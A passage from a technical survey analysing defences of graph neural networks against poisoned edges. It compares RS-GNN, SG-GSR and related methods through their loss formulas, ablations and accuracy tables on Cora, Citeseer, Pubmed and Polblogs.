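If all nodes of a class have the same vector, SuperGAT's scaled dot product can never score cross-class pairs higher on average than same-class pairs. It could therefore not produce the reversal in the last row of the table, and its gap would stop at zero. It also cannot reach the exact scores in the other rows, but its best possible gaps are similar, at 1.24 on the clean graph and 0.56 after 1,000 cross-class additions. With richer features, nodes of the same class have different vectors, and an attack could then still pull a node closer to its false neighbour than to some of its genuine ones.

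The analysis so far assumes that $x$ is a fixed description of each pair. This holds at the first layer, or for a predictor that uses only node features, as RS-GNN's does. At later layers, message passing has already made A and D look more alike, so the formula for target noise alone probably understates an adversarial edge's score.

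## Poisoned benchmarks: reweighting the positive examples by feature similarity

RS-GNN's link predictor takes only node features as input, but it is still trained on the edges of the attacked graph. To reduce the effect of false positives, Dai and colleagues multiply each positive example's term in the loss by a weight that is smaller when the two nodes have dissimilar features. On graphs poisoned by Metattack, RS-GNN is far more accurate than GCN or SuperGAT. However, at the published setting the weight is probably so close to 1 that it has little effect, and much of the gain seems to come from edges that RS-GNN adds to the graph.

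### From node features to a new graph

The link predictor is a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 64 units. It converts the features $x_i$ of each node into a vector $z_i$. The edge weight of a pair is

$$w_{ij} = \text{ReLU}(z_i^\top z_j)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Dai and colleagues use it instead of the sigmoid because the sigmoid made gradients vanish when the weights fed into a GCN.

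Training pushes the weights of observed edges towards 1 and those of unconnected pairs towards 0:

$$\mathcal{L}_E = \sum_i \sum_{j\in N_i}\Big[e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/\sigma^2}\,(w_{ij}-1)^2 + \sum_{n=1}^{Q} e^{\lVert x_i-x_n\rVert^2/\sigma^2}\, w_{in}^2\Big]$$

In this loss, $\sigma$ is a constant, not the sigmoid function. For each observed edge of node $i$, RS-GNN samples $Q = 50$ nodes $n$ that have no edge to $i$. The first exponential equals 1 when two nodes have identical features and falls towards 0 as their features diverge, so a suspicious positive example counts for less. The second rises from 1 as the features diverge, so a dissimilar unconnected pair counts for more. Both exponentials therefore lower the edge weights of dissimilar pairs.

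RS-GNN then builds a new graph from these weights, dropping every edge with a weight of 0.1 or less. For each node, it also lists the $K$ other nodes whose raw features have the highest cosine similarity to its own, and adds an edge to any that the link predictor scores above 0.1. It makes these lists once, so it does not have to score every pair of nodes in each round of training. On Cora, $K$ is 100 and the average paper has about four edges, so added edges could easily outnumber the original ones.

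A GCN classifies the nodes on the new graph. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_V + \lambda_E\, \mathcal{L}_E + \lambda_U \sum_{i\in U}\sum_{j} T_{ij}\,\lVert \hat y_i-\hat y_j\rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, $\hat y_i$ holds the predicted class probabilities of node $i$, and $T_{ij}$ equals the edge weight if that exceeds 0.8 and is 0 otherwise. This last term, called label smoothness, penalises different predictions for strongly connected nodes. The link predictor and the GCN train together, so the classification loss also changes the edge weights.

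### The pull of a false positive

In SuperGAT's loss, an observed edge pulls its two nodes together most strongly when its score is very low, whereas in RS-GNN such an edge may not pull at all. If the vectors of papers A and D have a negative dot product, the weight of the false edge A–D is 0, and a small change to the vectors leaves it at 0. This protects the predictor from some false positives, but a genuine edge between two papers with different vocabularies can also get stuck at 0.

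Pairs with a positive weight have a best value that follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero, as with the cross-entropy loss. Let $d^2$ be the squared distance between the features of a pair, and let $p$ and $q$ again be the shares of the positives and negatives that fit its description. Then

$$w^* = \frac{p}{p + Q\,q\,e^{2d^2/\sigma^2}}$$

This derivation leaves out the classification loss. If the exponential is close to 1, a pair needs a ratio $p/q$ of at least 5.6 to pass the threshold of 0.1. In a graph with seven equal classes and a homophily of 0.8, cross-class pairs have a ratio of 0.23 and a best weight of about 0.005. An attacker who adds 15% more edges, all between classes, raises that weight only to about 0.007. So the 50 negatives and the threshold can remove most cross-class edges without the similarity factors. They can also remove genuine edges, since an average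 same-class pair on the clean graph gets a weight of only 0.1. An edge survives only if its two papers are more alike than most papers in the same class.

The formula also shows that reweighting by feature similarity cannot separate an adversarial edge from a genuine edge with the same features, because the exponential depends only on features, which the predictor already sees. With unlimited data and capacity, training the predictor without the factors and discounting dissimilar pairs afterwards would give the same result. The factors could still affect which examples a small network fits best.

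### Accuracy on attacked graphs

Dai and colleagues designed RS-GNN for graphs with both few labels and bad edges. In their main experiments, 1% of the nodes had labels in Cora (about 25 papers), Cora-ML and Citeseer, and 10% had labels in Pubmed. They poisoned the graphs with Metattack at a perturbation rate of 15% and averaged the results over five runs.

| Graph | GCN, clean | RS-GNN, clean | GCN, attacked | SuperGAT, attacked | Jaccard pruning, attacked | RS-GNN, attacked |
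|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65.5% | 75.3% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 48.3% | 70.8% |
| Cora-ML | 72.4% | 75.6% | 13.2% | 18.6% | 48.9% | 73.2% |
| Citeseer | 64.8% | 71.2% | 26.6% | 42.3% | 57.9% | 68.0% |
| Pubmed | 85.9% | 86.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 86.3% |

*Node classification accuracy in Dai and colleagues. Jaccard pruning deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and then trains a GCN.*

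Under the attack, RS-GNN lost 4.5 percentage points on Cora, while GCN lost 38.7 and SuperGAT lost 27.5. Dai and colleagues also ran Nettack against a random 15% of the nodes. RS-GNN reached 67.8% on Cora under that attack, compared with 45.3% for GCN.

SuperGAT trained on the attacked edges with no protection against false positives, yet under Metattack it beat GCN by about 15 points on Cora and Citeseer. This fits the theoretical result that a contaminated link predictor can still do better than no learned weights. However, Metattack chooses its changes using a simplified GCN, so SuperGAT may have done better only because those changes transfer less well to an attention model. Under Nettack, SuperGAT was about a point worse than GCN on both graphs, and under random noise it was slightly worse on Cora and 2.4 points worse on Citeseer.

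RS-GNN was already 9.8 points ahead of GCN on clean Cora, so not all of its lead under attack comes from resisting the attack. With so few labels, most papers on the original graph are more than two edges from any labelled paper and play no part in training a two-layer GCN. Only 212 unlabelled papers on Cora are within two edges of a labelled one. There were 1,383 on the graph that RS-GNN built after random noise was applied, counting only edges with weights above 0.5. When Dai and colleagues raised the share of labelled nodes to 6%, RS-GNN's advantage became marginal on clean Cora but remained large under Metattack, so scarce labels explain only part of its advantage on the attacked graph.

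### How much the similarity factor changes the loss

The published experiments use $\sigma = 100$, so the loss divides squared feature distances by 10,000. Cora has 1,433 word features. If they take the values 0 and 1, the squared distance between two papers is the number of words that appear in only one of them. This distance is at most 1,433, so the factor on a positive example is at least $e^{-0.1433}$, or about 0.867. The factor is this low only when the two papers share no words and together use the entire vocabulary.

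Realistic distances are much smaller. Suppose that papers A, B and D each contain 20 of the words, and that A shares eight of its words with B and none with D. The squared distances are 24 and 40, so the factors are 0.998 for the genuine edge A–B and 0.996 for the adversarial edge A–D. The loss therefore counts the adversarial edge almost as much as the genuine one. When the factor on the negatives is included, the odds $w^*/(1-w^*)$ for a pair like A–D still fall by only 0.8%. If the features were scaled so that each paper's values summed to 1, the difference would be even smaller.

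To halve the influence of A–D, $\sigma$ would have to be about 7.6. The appendix tests values from 30 to 1,000 on graphs attacked with Metattack at 15%:

| $\sigma$ | Factor for A–D | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.957 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 66.1% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 70.8% | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| 300 | 0.9996 | 70.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 68.9% | 72.4% | 66.5% |

*The factor is calculated for two papers with 20 words each and none in common. The accuracies are from Dai and colleagues.*

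Dai and colleagues take the decline in accuracy at large $\sigma$ as evidence that the reweighting works, because all examples count about equally at those values. But if the features are 0 or 1, the examples already count about equally at $\sigma = 100$. On Cora, accuracy drops by 1.9 points between 100 and 1,000, while the standard deviation over five runs at 1,000 is 2.8. The 1.5-point drop on Citeseer is harder to attribute to chance, as the standard deviations there are 0.4 and 1.0. It could mean that the features or $\sigma$ have a different scale in practice. Dai and colleagues have released the code, the attacked graphs and the scripts for the main results, so anyone can check this by printing the factors for the adversarial edges. Removing nearly all of the reweighting lowers accuracy by at most two points in this table, and RS-GNN remains about 42 points ahead of GCN on Cora.

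### Evidence that false positives still harm the predictor

Dai and colleagues also varied $\lambda_E$, the weight on the link prediction loss, from 0.003 to 30 on Cora. Accuracy stayed high at large values on the clean graph but fell on the perturbed graph when $\lambda_E$ was too large. They explain that a predictor that faithfully reproduces a badly corrupted graph assesses edges poorly.

The predictor receives no messages from neighbours, so the drop suggests noise in its training targets rather than in its inputs. It also suggests that the similarity factors do not cancel the effect of the false positives. If they did, raising the loss weight $\lambda_E$ should have been as harmless on the perturbed graph as on the clean one. A larger $\lambda_E$ also reduces the relative influence of the classification loss, but that happens on both graphs.

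Another variant of RS-GNN uses a GCN as the link predictor instead of a multilayer perceptron. It trains on the same positives but computes its scores from node vectors that already include information passed along adversarial edges. On Cora, it performed much worse than the original under both Metattack and random noise. Keeping message passing out of the link predictor therefore seems to matter much more than the similarity factors do. Part of the difference could arise because a GCN smooths neighbouring vectors, which makes connected nodes look alike even on a clean graph.

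### Removing bad edges and adding new ones

Jaccard pruning only removes edges and trains no link predictor, so its results give a rough idea of how much removal alone can help. Under Metattack, it improved on GCN by 21.5 points on Cora, about half of RS-GNN's 44-point gain. Its gain was about 60% of RS-GNN's on Cora-ML and about three quarters on Citeseer. The rest of RS-GNN's gain is not necessarily due to added edges, since RS-GNN may remove bad edges more accurately.

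Dai and colleagues' ablations show that the added edges matter too. RS-GNN did much better than a version that kept the label-smoothness term but only reweighted and removed existing edges. It also did much better than a version without label smoothness, though that gap narrowed as the number of labels grew.

The clearest numbers under Metattack come from varying $K$, the number of candidate new edges per node. The link prediction loss and the treatment of existing edges do not change with $K$.

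| Candidates per node | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 44.8% | 63.3% |
| 100 | 70.8% | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 69.5% | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| 400 | 68.2% | 69.0% | 67.8% |

On Cora-ML, reducing the number of candidates from 200 to 50 lowered RS-GNN's accuracy by 28.4 points, to below that of Jaccard pruning. On Cora and Citeseer, accuracy with 50 candidates was only about 4.5 points below the best result. (The main text gives $K$ as 300 for Cora-ML and 400 for Citeseer, but the accuracies it reports match the ones for 200 here.) Even at 50, a node has many more candidates than original neighbours, so these results do not show how RS-GNN would do with no added edges.

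The threshold had a smaller effect. With a threshold of 0, which keeps every pair with a positive weight, accuracy on Cora was 65.5% instead of 70.8%. The threshold applies to both old and new edges, so this difference doesn't separate their effects either.

Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, keep all the false edges and add edges from each node to a few nodes with similar features, giving closer matches higher weights. They compared this with a learned repair method modelled on RS-GNN, using 20 labels per class and graphs with random false edges. The table gives their results after adding false edges equal to 90% of the original edge count.

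| Graph | GCN | GCN with added feature-based edges | GCN with RS-GNN-style repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 67.9% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| Cora-ML | 69.7% | 72.0% | 77.4% |
| Citeseer | 56.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% |
| Pubmed | 68.1% | 70.0% | 67.4% |

On the first three graphs, adding edges without removing any achieved 30% to 64% of the gain from learned repair. The rest could come from down-weighting false edges or from choosing better edges to add. Learned repair did not help on Pubmed, and on the clean version of that graph it reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 67.2%, so replacing the original graph can do harm when little was wrong with it.

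Goel and Kanniainen's full method, TAGR, also reweights the original edges, but with a fixed formula instead of a trained link predictor. The formula combines feature similarity with structural measures such as the number of neighbours two nodes share. It multiplies each edge's weight by a number between 0.5 and 1.5, so a false edge always keeps at least half its original weight. This step made little difference at the 90% rate, raising accuracy on Citeseer from 60.5% to 61.3% and leaving it at 72.3% on Cora. TAGR has no link prediction loss, so it does not use false edges as positive training examples. These tests used random noise, and the results may not apply to edges an attacker has chosen.

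### Learned weights under random noise

Dai and colleagues plotted the learned weights of normal and false edges on Cora and Cora-ML. The false edges had clearly lower weights. Some normal edges also had very low weights, which Dai and colleagues attribute to noise already in the original graphs. Alternatively, the predictor may have failed to recognise genuine citations between papers with different vocabularies.

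These histograms come from graphs with 30% random noise, not from attacked graphs. Random false edges don't change an ideal predictor's ranking, so we would expect this separation even without protection against false positives. RS-GNN's accuracy under Metattack suggests that its weights remained useful there, but accuracy also depends on the added edges and the label-smoothness term.

### Dependence on the features

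RS-GNN's link predictor, similarity factors and candidate lists all use the same node features. The design therefore requires features that correlate with a node's class and that the attacker has not changed. Word lists in citation graphs meet the first condition fairly well. Polblogs has no node features, so the predictor would have nothing to learn from. The attacks in these experiments changed only edges, so they met the second condition. Dai and colleagues left false attributes to future work, such as fake details that social-network users enter to protect their privacy.

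If an attacker could edit features, they could make the genetics paper D resemble paper A, which is about neural networks. The predictor would then give a false edge A–D a higher weight, and the loss would no longer discount it as a positive example. D could also enter A's list of candidates, and RS-GNN might then add the edge A–D even if the attacker had changed no edges.

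## Poisoned benchmarks: training the link predictor on a clean sub-graph

RS-GNN trains on every observed edge but is designed to give suspicious ones less weight, while SG-GSR (In et al., 2024) leaves them out of training. On Cora under Metattack at a 25% perturbation rate, leaving them out raises SuperGAT's accuracy from 62.6% to 80.6%, and two further steps bring it to about 83%. However, leaving out a false edge removes its false messages as well as its false label. Results for models with no link predictor suggest that removing the messages alone could explain a gain of this size.

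### Choosing which edges to keep

SG-GSR first scores every observed edge on feature similarity and structural proximity. Feature similarity is the cosine similarity between the features of the edge's two nodes, and structural proximity is the cosine similarity between their node2vec vectors. Node2vec, an embedding method, takes random walks over the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear near each other on those walks.

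The method ranks the edges by each score, keeps the top share of each ranking, and takes the edges that appear in both:

$$\tilde E = \tilde E^{\text{sp}} \cap \tilde E^{\text{fs}}, \qquad |\tilde E^{\text{sp}}| = \lfloor \lambda_{\text{sp}} |E| \rfloor, \quad |\tilde E^{\text{fs}}| = \lfloor \lambda_{\text{fs}} |E| \rfloor$$

If $\lambda_{\text{sp}}$ is 0.9 and $\lambda_{\text{fs}}$ is 0.5, for example, between 40 and 50 of every 100 edges remain. SG-GSR filters the edges once, before training. Node2vec took 23 seconds on Cora and 219 seconds on Pubmed, which has about eight times as many nodes.

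Node2vec also learns from the attacked graph, so false positive edges affect it too. Walks that cross the adversarial edge A–D bring the vectors of A and D closer together. But a node's vector depends on many walks, and when a false edge joins two distant parts of the graph, there are few other short paths between its endpoints to bring their vectors together. In et al. found that keeping fewer edges, chosen by structural proximity, still left a smaller share of false ones.

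They tuned the two shares separately for each graph and attack:

| Graph | Metattack: structure | Metattack: features | With noisy features: structure | With noisy features: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| Citeseer | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| Pubmed | 90% | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Amazon | 50% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Polblogs | 30% | 100% | – | – |

*Share of edges that each criterion keeps in In and colleagues' experiments. At 100%, the criterion removes nothing. Amazon is a graph of products that customers buy together.*

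On Cora and Citeseer, SG-GSR extracts the sub-graph by dropping the edges with the least similar features, much as Jaccard pruning does. It does not use structural proximity on these datasets, even when the features are noisy. On Polblogs it uses structure alone. It takes the intersection of the two criteria only on Pubmed under Metattack and on Amazon with noisy features.

### Discarded edges and skewed degrees

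In and colleagues measured the clean rate, the share of kept edges that are genuine. On attacked Cora, the rate was 96% when they kept the top half of the edges by feature similarity and 98% when they kept the top 30%. Combining these rates with the edge counts Jin and colleagues reported for the same graph gives a rough idea of what extraction removes.

| Edges kept | Clean rate | False edges kept | Genuine edges lost |
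|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 981 | 0 |
| 50% | 96% | about 115 | about 2,000 (42%) |
| 30% | 98% | about 35 | about 3,100 (65%) |

Keeping half of the edges removes almost 90% of the false ones and lowers their share of the positives from 17% to 4%, but about 70% of the discarded edges are genuine. A small sub-graph is almost entirely clean but limits how well the model can learn, as In and colleagues note in their conference slides. With 40% of the edges, about 95% of them clean, node classification was still far less accurate than on the unattacked graph.

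Extraction also makes node degrees more uneven. Nodes with many edges dominate the sub-graph, so few of the link predictor's training examples involve nodes with few edges. Most nodes in real graphs have few edges, and In et al. found that attacks reduce accuracy more on these nodes.

When SG-GSR selects edges by feature similarity, pairs below the cut-off disappear from the positives but still appear among the negatives. Their $p$ is then 0. Since the best score is $\log(p/q)$, an ideal predictor would lower their scores without limit, including the scores of genuine citations between papers with different vocabularies. In practice, the shared matrix $W$ and regularisation would prevent this extreme, but extraction still trains the predictor to rely on feature similarity, as well as correcting false labels.

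### Adding edges and balancing the loss

To make up for the lost edges, SG-GSR adds new ones that meet three criteria: similar features, structural proximity and similar predicted classes. It lists each node's $k$ nearest neighbours by features and, separately, by node2vec vectors. On Cora, $k$ is 5. During training, it compares the predicted class probabilities $P_i$ and $P_j$ of each listed pair using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

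$$\text{JSD}_{ij} = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(P_i \,\|\, M_{ij}) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(P_j \,\|\, M_{ij}), \qquad M_{ij} = \tfrac12 (P_i + P_j)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model gives papers A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the first of two classes, their JSD is 0.01. If it gives A and D probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their JSD is 0.37. SG-GSR adds the pairs with the lowest values from each list and updates the selection every training round.

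On Cora under Metattack, each list contributes 0.9 new edges for every extracted edge, so SG-GSR may have added up to 64% of the positives. These added edges can also be false positives if the model confuses two classes and links papers in one to papers in the other.

The last training step addresses the uneven degrees. SG-GSR calls a node low-degree if it has fewer edges than the median node. It splits the positives into low–low, high–low and high–high pairs, computes the link prediction loss for each group, and adds the results:

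$$\mathcal{L}_E = \mathcal{L}_{LL} + \mathcal{L}_{HL} + \mathcal{L}_{HH}$$

Each term is an average over its own group, so an edge in a small group counts for more. If the low–low, low–high and high–high groups contain 200, 800 and 2,000 edges, a low–low edge has ten times the influence of a high–high edge. False positives that remain after extraction are weighted in the same way. The final version of SG-GSR also has a middle category of nodes, which makes six groups.

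Summing the average losses of the six groups gives about six times one average loss, so grouping also gives link prediction more weight relative to classification. This may explain part of its benefit. On Cora under Metattack, grouping raised accuracy by 2.5 points for low-degree nodes and 2.3 points for high-degree nodes, although it was meant to help the low-degree ones. With noisy features, the gains were 4.4 and 2.3 points, which fits that purpose better.

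At prediction time, SG-GSR applies the learned matrices to the full attacked graph instead of the sub-graph. It computes an attention weight for every observed edge and passes messages along all of them, including the adversarial edges, so it has to give those edges low weights.

### Accuracy under Metattack

In and colleagues labelled 10% of the nodes and averaged the results over three runs. On Cora, Metattack at a 25% rate reduced SuperGAT's accuracy from 85.4% to 62.6%. They then added the parts of SG-GSR one at a time:

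| Version | Cora | Citeseer | Cora, noisy features | Citeseer, noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 62.6% | 64.5% | 56.5% | 57.1% |
| + extraction | 80.6% | 74.4% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| + random added edges | 78.0% | 73.6% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| + selected added edges (instead of random) | 82.1% | 74.7% | 64.3% | 62.6% |
| + grouped loss | 83.4% | 75.2% | 67.6% | 66.8% |

*Node classification accuracy under Metattack at a 25% rate. In the main comparison, the full method has 83.1% on Cora.*

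When the features are intact, extraction accounts for 18.0 of the 20.8 points gained on Cora and 9.9 of the 10.7 on Citeseer. When they are noisy, it accounts for 2.1 of 11.1 points on Cora and 3.8 of 9.7 on Citeseer, so most of the improvement comes from the added edges and the grouped loss. Adding random edges lowers accuracy in all four cases, by about 9 to 12 points when the features are noisy, so SG-GSR's accuracy depends heavily on which edges it adds.

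Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, tested SG-GSR again over ten runs, and it did less well on Cora and Citeseer.

| Graph | Metattack 25%, original | Metattack 25%, re-test | Nettack, original | Nettack, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 68.0% |
| Citeseer | 75.2% | 72.7% | 83.1% | 73.8% |
| Pubmed | 87.3% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 73.5% |
| Polblogs | 87.8% | 87.8% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

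*Accuracy of SG-GSR in In and colleagues and in Wang and colleagues. Nettack makes five changes per target.*

On Cora under Metattack, SG-GSR was still 30 points ahead of GCN in the re-test and about 8 points ahead of the next best defence. STABLE, another defence that removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, fell more than SG-GSR between the two studies, from 79.0% to 69.6%, so the attacked graphs or data splits may have been harder in the re-test. Under Nettack on Cora, two other defences scored slightly higher than SG-GSR.

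### Corrupted and missing features

RS-GNN nearly matches SG-GSR when the node features are informative. On Cora under Metattack, In and colleagues measured 81.8% for RS-GNN and 83.1% for SG-GSR. To test unreliable features, they added random noise to the features of half the nodes as well as attacking the edges.

| Graph | Condition | SuperGAT | RS-GNN | SG-GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Metattack | 62.6% | 81.8% | 83.1% |
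| Cora | Metattack, noisy features | 56.5% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| Citeseer | Metattack | 64.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |
| Citeseer | Metattack, noisy features | 57.1% | 64.0% | 66.8% |
| Pubmed | Metattack | 74.4% | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| Pubmed | Metattack, noisy features | 58.4% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Polblogs | Metattack | 79.6% | 65.0% | 87.8% |

Feature noise lowers both methods' scores by about 16 points on Cora. SG-GSR stays 1.9 points ahead, but the standard deviations over three runs are 2.1 for RS-GNN and 1.4 for SG-GSR, so the lead could be due to chance. Under Nettack with noisy features, SG-GSR leads by 8.5 points on Citeseer, while RS-GNN is slightly ahead on Pubmed.

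The noise is severe enough to explain why extraction helps so little. Suppose papers A and B each contain 20 of Cora's 1,433 words and share eight of them, so their cosine similarity is 0.4. The experiment adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every feature of an affected node. If only A is affected, the expected similarity drops to about 0.09. If B is affected too, it drops to about 0.02, with random variation of about the same size, so the genuine edge A–B looks no better than a false one. In and colleagues found that the clean rate for the top half of the edges fell from 96% to 88%, which leaves about 350 false positives in the sub-graph instead of about 115.

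Polblogs separates the two methods much more clearly. It has no node features, so In and colleagues gave each blog a single feature that no other blog has, which makes the similarity of every pair 0. As a result, RS-GNN's candidate lists are arbitrary and its similarity factors are the same for all pairs. Its link predictor can only learn a separate vector for each blog from the observed edges, including the false ones. RS-GNN also uses this predictor to choose new edges, whereas SuperGAT only reweights existing ones, which may be why RS-GNN did almost 15 points worse than SuperGAT. SG-GSR could rely on node2vec and did about 8 points better than SuperGAT. This is the best evidence that structural proximity remains useful on an attacked graph.

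In real networks, false features can also cause false edges. For example, a fake profile on a social network attracts followers who would otherwise have no connection to that user, and those connections can lead to wrong labels. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (Yoon et al., 2025) simulated this chain of errors. At the highest noise level, 50%, SG-GSR reached 64.3% on Cora and RS-GNN 59.9%. On Citeseer, RS-GNN was half a point ahead of SG-GSR. The paper's own method, DA-GNN, beat both, with 69.7% on Cora and 59.0% on Citeseer. According to the paper, SG-GSR assumes clean labels because it uses predicted classes to choose new edges.

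### The learned attention weights

In and colleagues plotted the last layer's attention weights on Cora under Metattack. SG-GSR gave most adversarial edges weights close to zero and tended to give genuine edges larger ones, separating the two groups more than SuperGAT did. This is direct evidence that SG-GSR discounts adversarial edges during message passing, but it does not show that cleaner link prediction labels are the reason.

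In the last layer, the transformed vector $W h_i$ has one entry per class, so it gives provisional class scores for node $i$. The dot product of two such vectors is large when both nodes have high scores for the same class. Most of Metattack's added edges join different classes, so any change that improves classification should also lower the weights of adversarial edges. Cleaner messages during training could therefore lower these weights even if the link prediction labels stayed the same.

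Degree also affects the histograms. The softmax divides a total weight of 1 among a node and its neighbours, so if all scores are equal, an edge gets a weight of 0.5 at a node with one neighbour and 0.05 at a node with 19. A fairer comparison would rank each node's adversarial edges against its own genuine ones.

### False labels or false messages

SuperGAT's drop in accuracy on a poisoned graph does not show whether false labels or false messages caused it. The extraction results don't separate the two causes either, because extraction cleans the labels and the messages at once. It also removes genuine edges and limits the classification loss to labelled nodes that remain in the sub-graph.

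SG-GSR predicts on the full attacked graph, so its gain must come from better parameters rather than from a cleaner graph at prediction time. This agrees with Zügner and Günnemann's finding that most of Metattack's harm comes through training. False messages during training can damage the parameters, just as false labels can.

Another experiment by In and colleagues suggests how large the effect of messages could be. To check that the extracted sub-graph still resembled the original graph, they trained GCN and GAT, neither of which has a link prediction loss, on different graphs and tested them on the original, unattacked one.

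| Model and graph | Trained on original | Trained on attacked | Trained on extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 83.8% | 43.2% | 81.5% |
| GAT, Cora | 83.9% | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| GCN, Citeseer | 71.9% | 45.3% | 71.3% |
| GAT, Citeseer | 73.8% | 63.5% | 73.7% |

Extraction improved GAT by 26.1 points on Cora and 10.2 points on Citeseer, although GAT has no positive examples to clean. SuperGAT, which has positive examples, gained 18.0 and 9.9 points. The figures are not strictly comparable, because GAT was tested on a clean graph and SuperGAT on an attacked one. Even so, GAT's gains make it hard to attribute most of SuperGAT's improvement to the removal of false positives.

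In and colleagues varied $\lambda_E$, the weight on the link prediction loss, from 0.2 to 5 on attacked Cora and Citeseer. SG-GSR tended to become more accurate as the weight increased, while RS-GNN, which trains on the contaminated positives, became less accurate on perturbed Cora when the weight was too large. This is some evidence that false positives make link prediction harmful and extraction makes it useful, but the two models have different losses, and SG-GSR also has cleaner messages. Running the same sweep on plain SuperGAT would be more informative, especially if it included $\lambda_E = 0$. The SuperGAT baseline always had a weight of at least 0.2, so we can't tell whether switching off the link prediction loss would have helped.

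### A two-by-two experiment

Separating the two explanations requires four versions of SuperGAT. Each uses one list of edges for message passing and another for positive training examples, with the adversarial edges included in both lists, only one of them, or neither.

| | Positives include adversarial edges | Positives exclude adversarial edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages include adversarial edges** | 62.6% (SuperGAT) | unknown |
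| **Messages exclude adversarial edges** | unknown | 80.6% (SuperGAT with extraction) |

*Accuracy on Cora under Metattack at a 25% rate. The bottom-right figure is only an approximation, since extraction misses some adversarial edges and removes many genuine ones.*

If false positives caused nearly all the harm, the top-right cell would be close to 80.6% and the bottom-left cell close to 62.6%. If false messages caused it, the two values would be the other way round. To measure whether the two kinds of noise reinforce each other, write $Y_{mp}$ for accuracy, where $m$ is 1 if the messages are clean, $p$ is 1 if the positives are clean, and each is 0 otherwise. The interaction is

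$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

It is negative if false messages and false positives together do more harm than the sum of what each does alone.

The experimenter knows which edges Metattack added, so they should remove exactly those instead of estimating them from feature similarity. Otherwise the clean versions would also lose genuine edges and learn a stronger preference for similar features. All four versions should use the same labelled nodes, sampled negatives and random seeds, and make predictions on the full attacked graph. The experimenter should test each version at several values of $\lambda_E$. When $\lambda_E = 0$, the list of positives should make no difference, which gives a simple check of the code.

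In and colleagues have released their code, and the main change the experiment requires is using separate edge lists for message passing and the link prediction loss. No published node-classification study appears to have done this for SuperGAT or SG-GSR. The closest published test is in *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction*, where Zhou and colleagues tested input noise and target noise separately and together, but they studied link prediction rather than node classification.

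### Partial tests of false targets

Two later ablations come closer to changing only the training targets. The first is in the 2025 paper on DA-GNN. DA-GNN keeps all observed edges as positives but gives suspicious ones lower targets, as low as 0.9 compared with nearly 1 for trusted edges. It identifies suspicious edges by the link probabilities that the model assigns early in training, on the assumption that a network fits clean examples first.

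When In and colleagues removed this adjustment from a simplified version of DA-GNN, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.1 points on Cora and between −0.5 and +0.5 points on Citeseer across the three noise levels they tested. The adjustment had little effect, but it was also mild, since lowering a target from 1 to 0.9 under DA-GNN's squared loss reduces the best edge weight by only 10%. A false positive with a target of 0.9 still pulls its two nodes together, so the result does not show that false positives are harmless.

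The full version of DA-GNN could strengthen this pull under Metattack. It compares the target with a mixture, $\theta \hat p_{ij} + (1-\theta)s_{ij}$, instead of the predicted weight $\hat p_{ij}$ alone. Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the features and $\theta$ sets the balance. If $s_{ij}$ is high, the mixture is already close to the target and the edge pulls less. This suits false edges that arise from fake but similar profiles, but Metattack mostly joins dissimilar nodes. With $\theta = 0.5$, a predicted weight of 0.5 and a target of 0.9, an edge with a feature similarity of 0 pulls 2.6 times as hard as one with a similarity of 0.8.

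The other ablation, by Wang and colleagues, found a larger effect. Their method, RGDM, trains a generator on the attacked graph and uses it to add labelled synthetic nodes, with edges to the original ones. The generator learns by reconstructing observed edges, so adversarial edges are false targets for it too. To counter this, RGDM learns to select reliable edges and adds a loss term that uses only these as targets. Without this term, the accuracy of a GCN trained on the enlarged graph fell from 61.4% to 56.7% on Cora, under Metattack at a 25% rate, and by 3.2 to 3.9 points on Citeseer, Polblogs and Pubmed.

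RGDM also uses its edge selection to filter messages inside the generator, and removing the loss term should leave that filter in place. The drop therefore suggests that false reconstruction targets do some harm even when messages are filtered. But the loss term also discourages the generator from producing edges in general, which could account for part of its benefit. The test also used a plain GCN as the final classifier, so the result concerns the quality of the synthetic nodes, not the attention weights that a link predictor learns.

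Adding RGDM's synthetic nodes to SG-GSR raised accuracy under the same attack by 1.3 points on Cora, 2.6 on Citeseer, 1.0 on Polblogs and 1.4 on Pubmed. An older generator, DoG, which learns to reproduce all observed edges, lowered SG-GSR's accuracy on Cora from 77.8% to 75.6%. Adding edge selection to DoG raised it to 76.6%. Edge selection changes both the messages and the targets inside the generator, so it has the same confound as SG-GSR's extraction step.

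## Poisoned benchmarks: refining the graph without taking observed edges as truth

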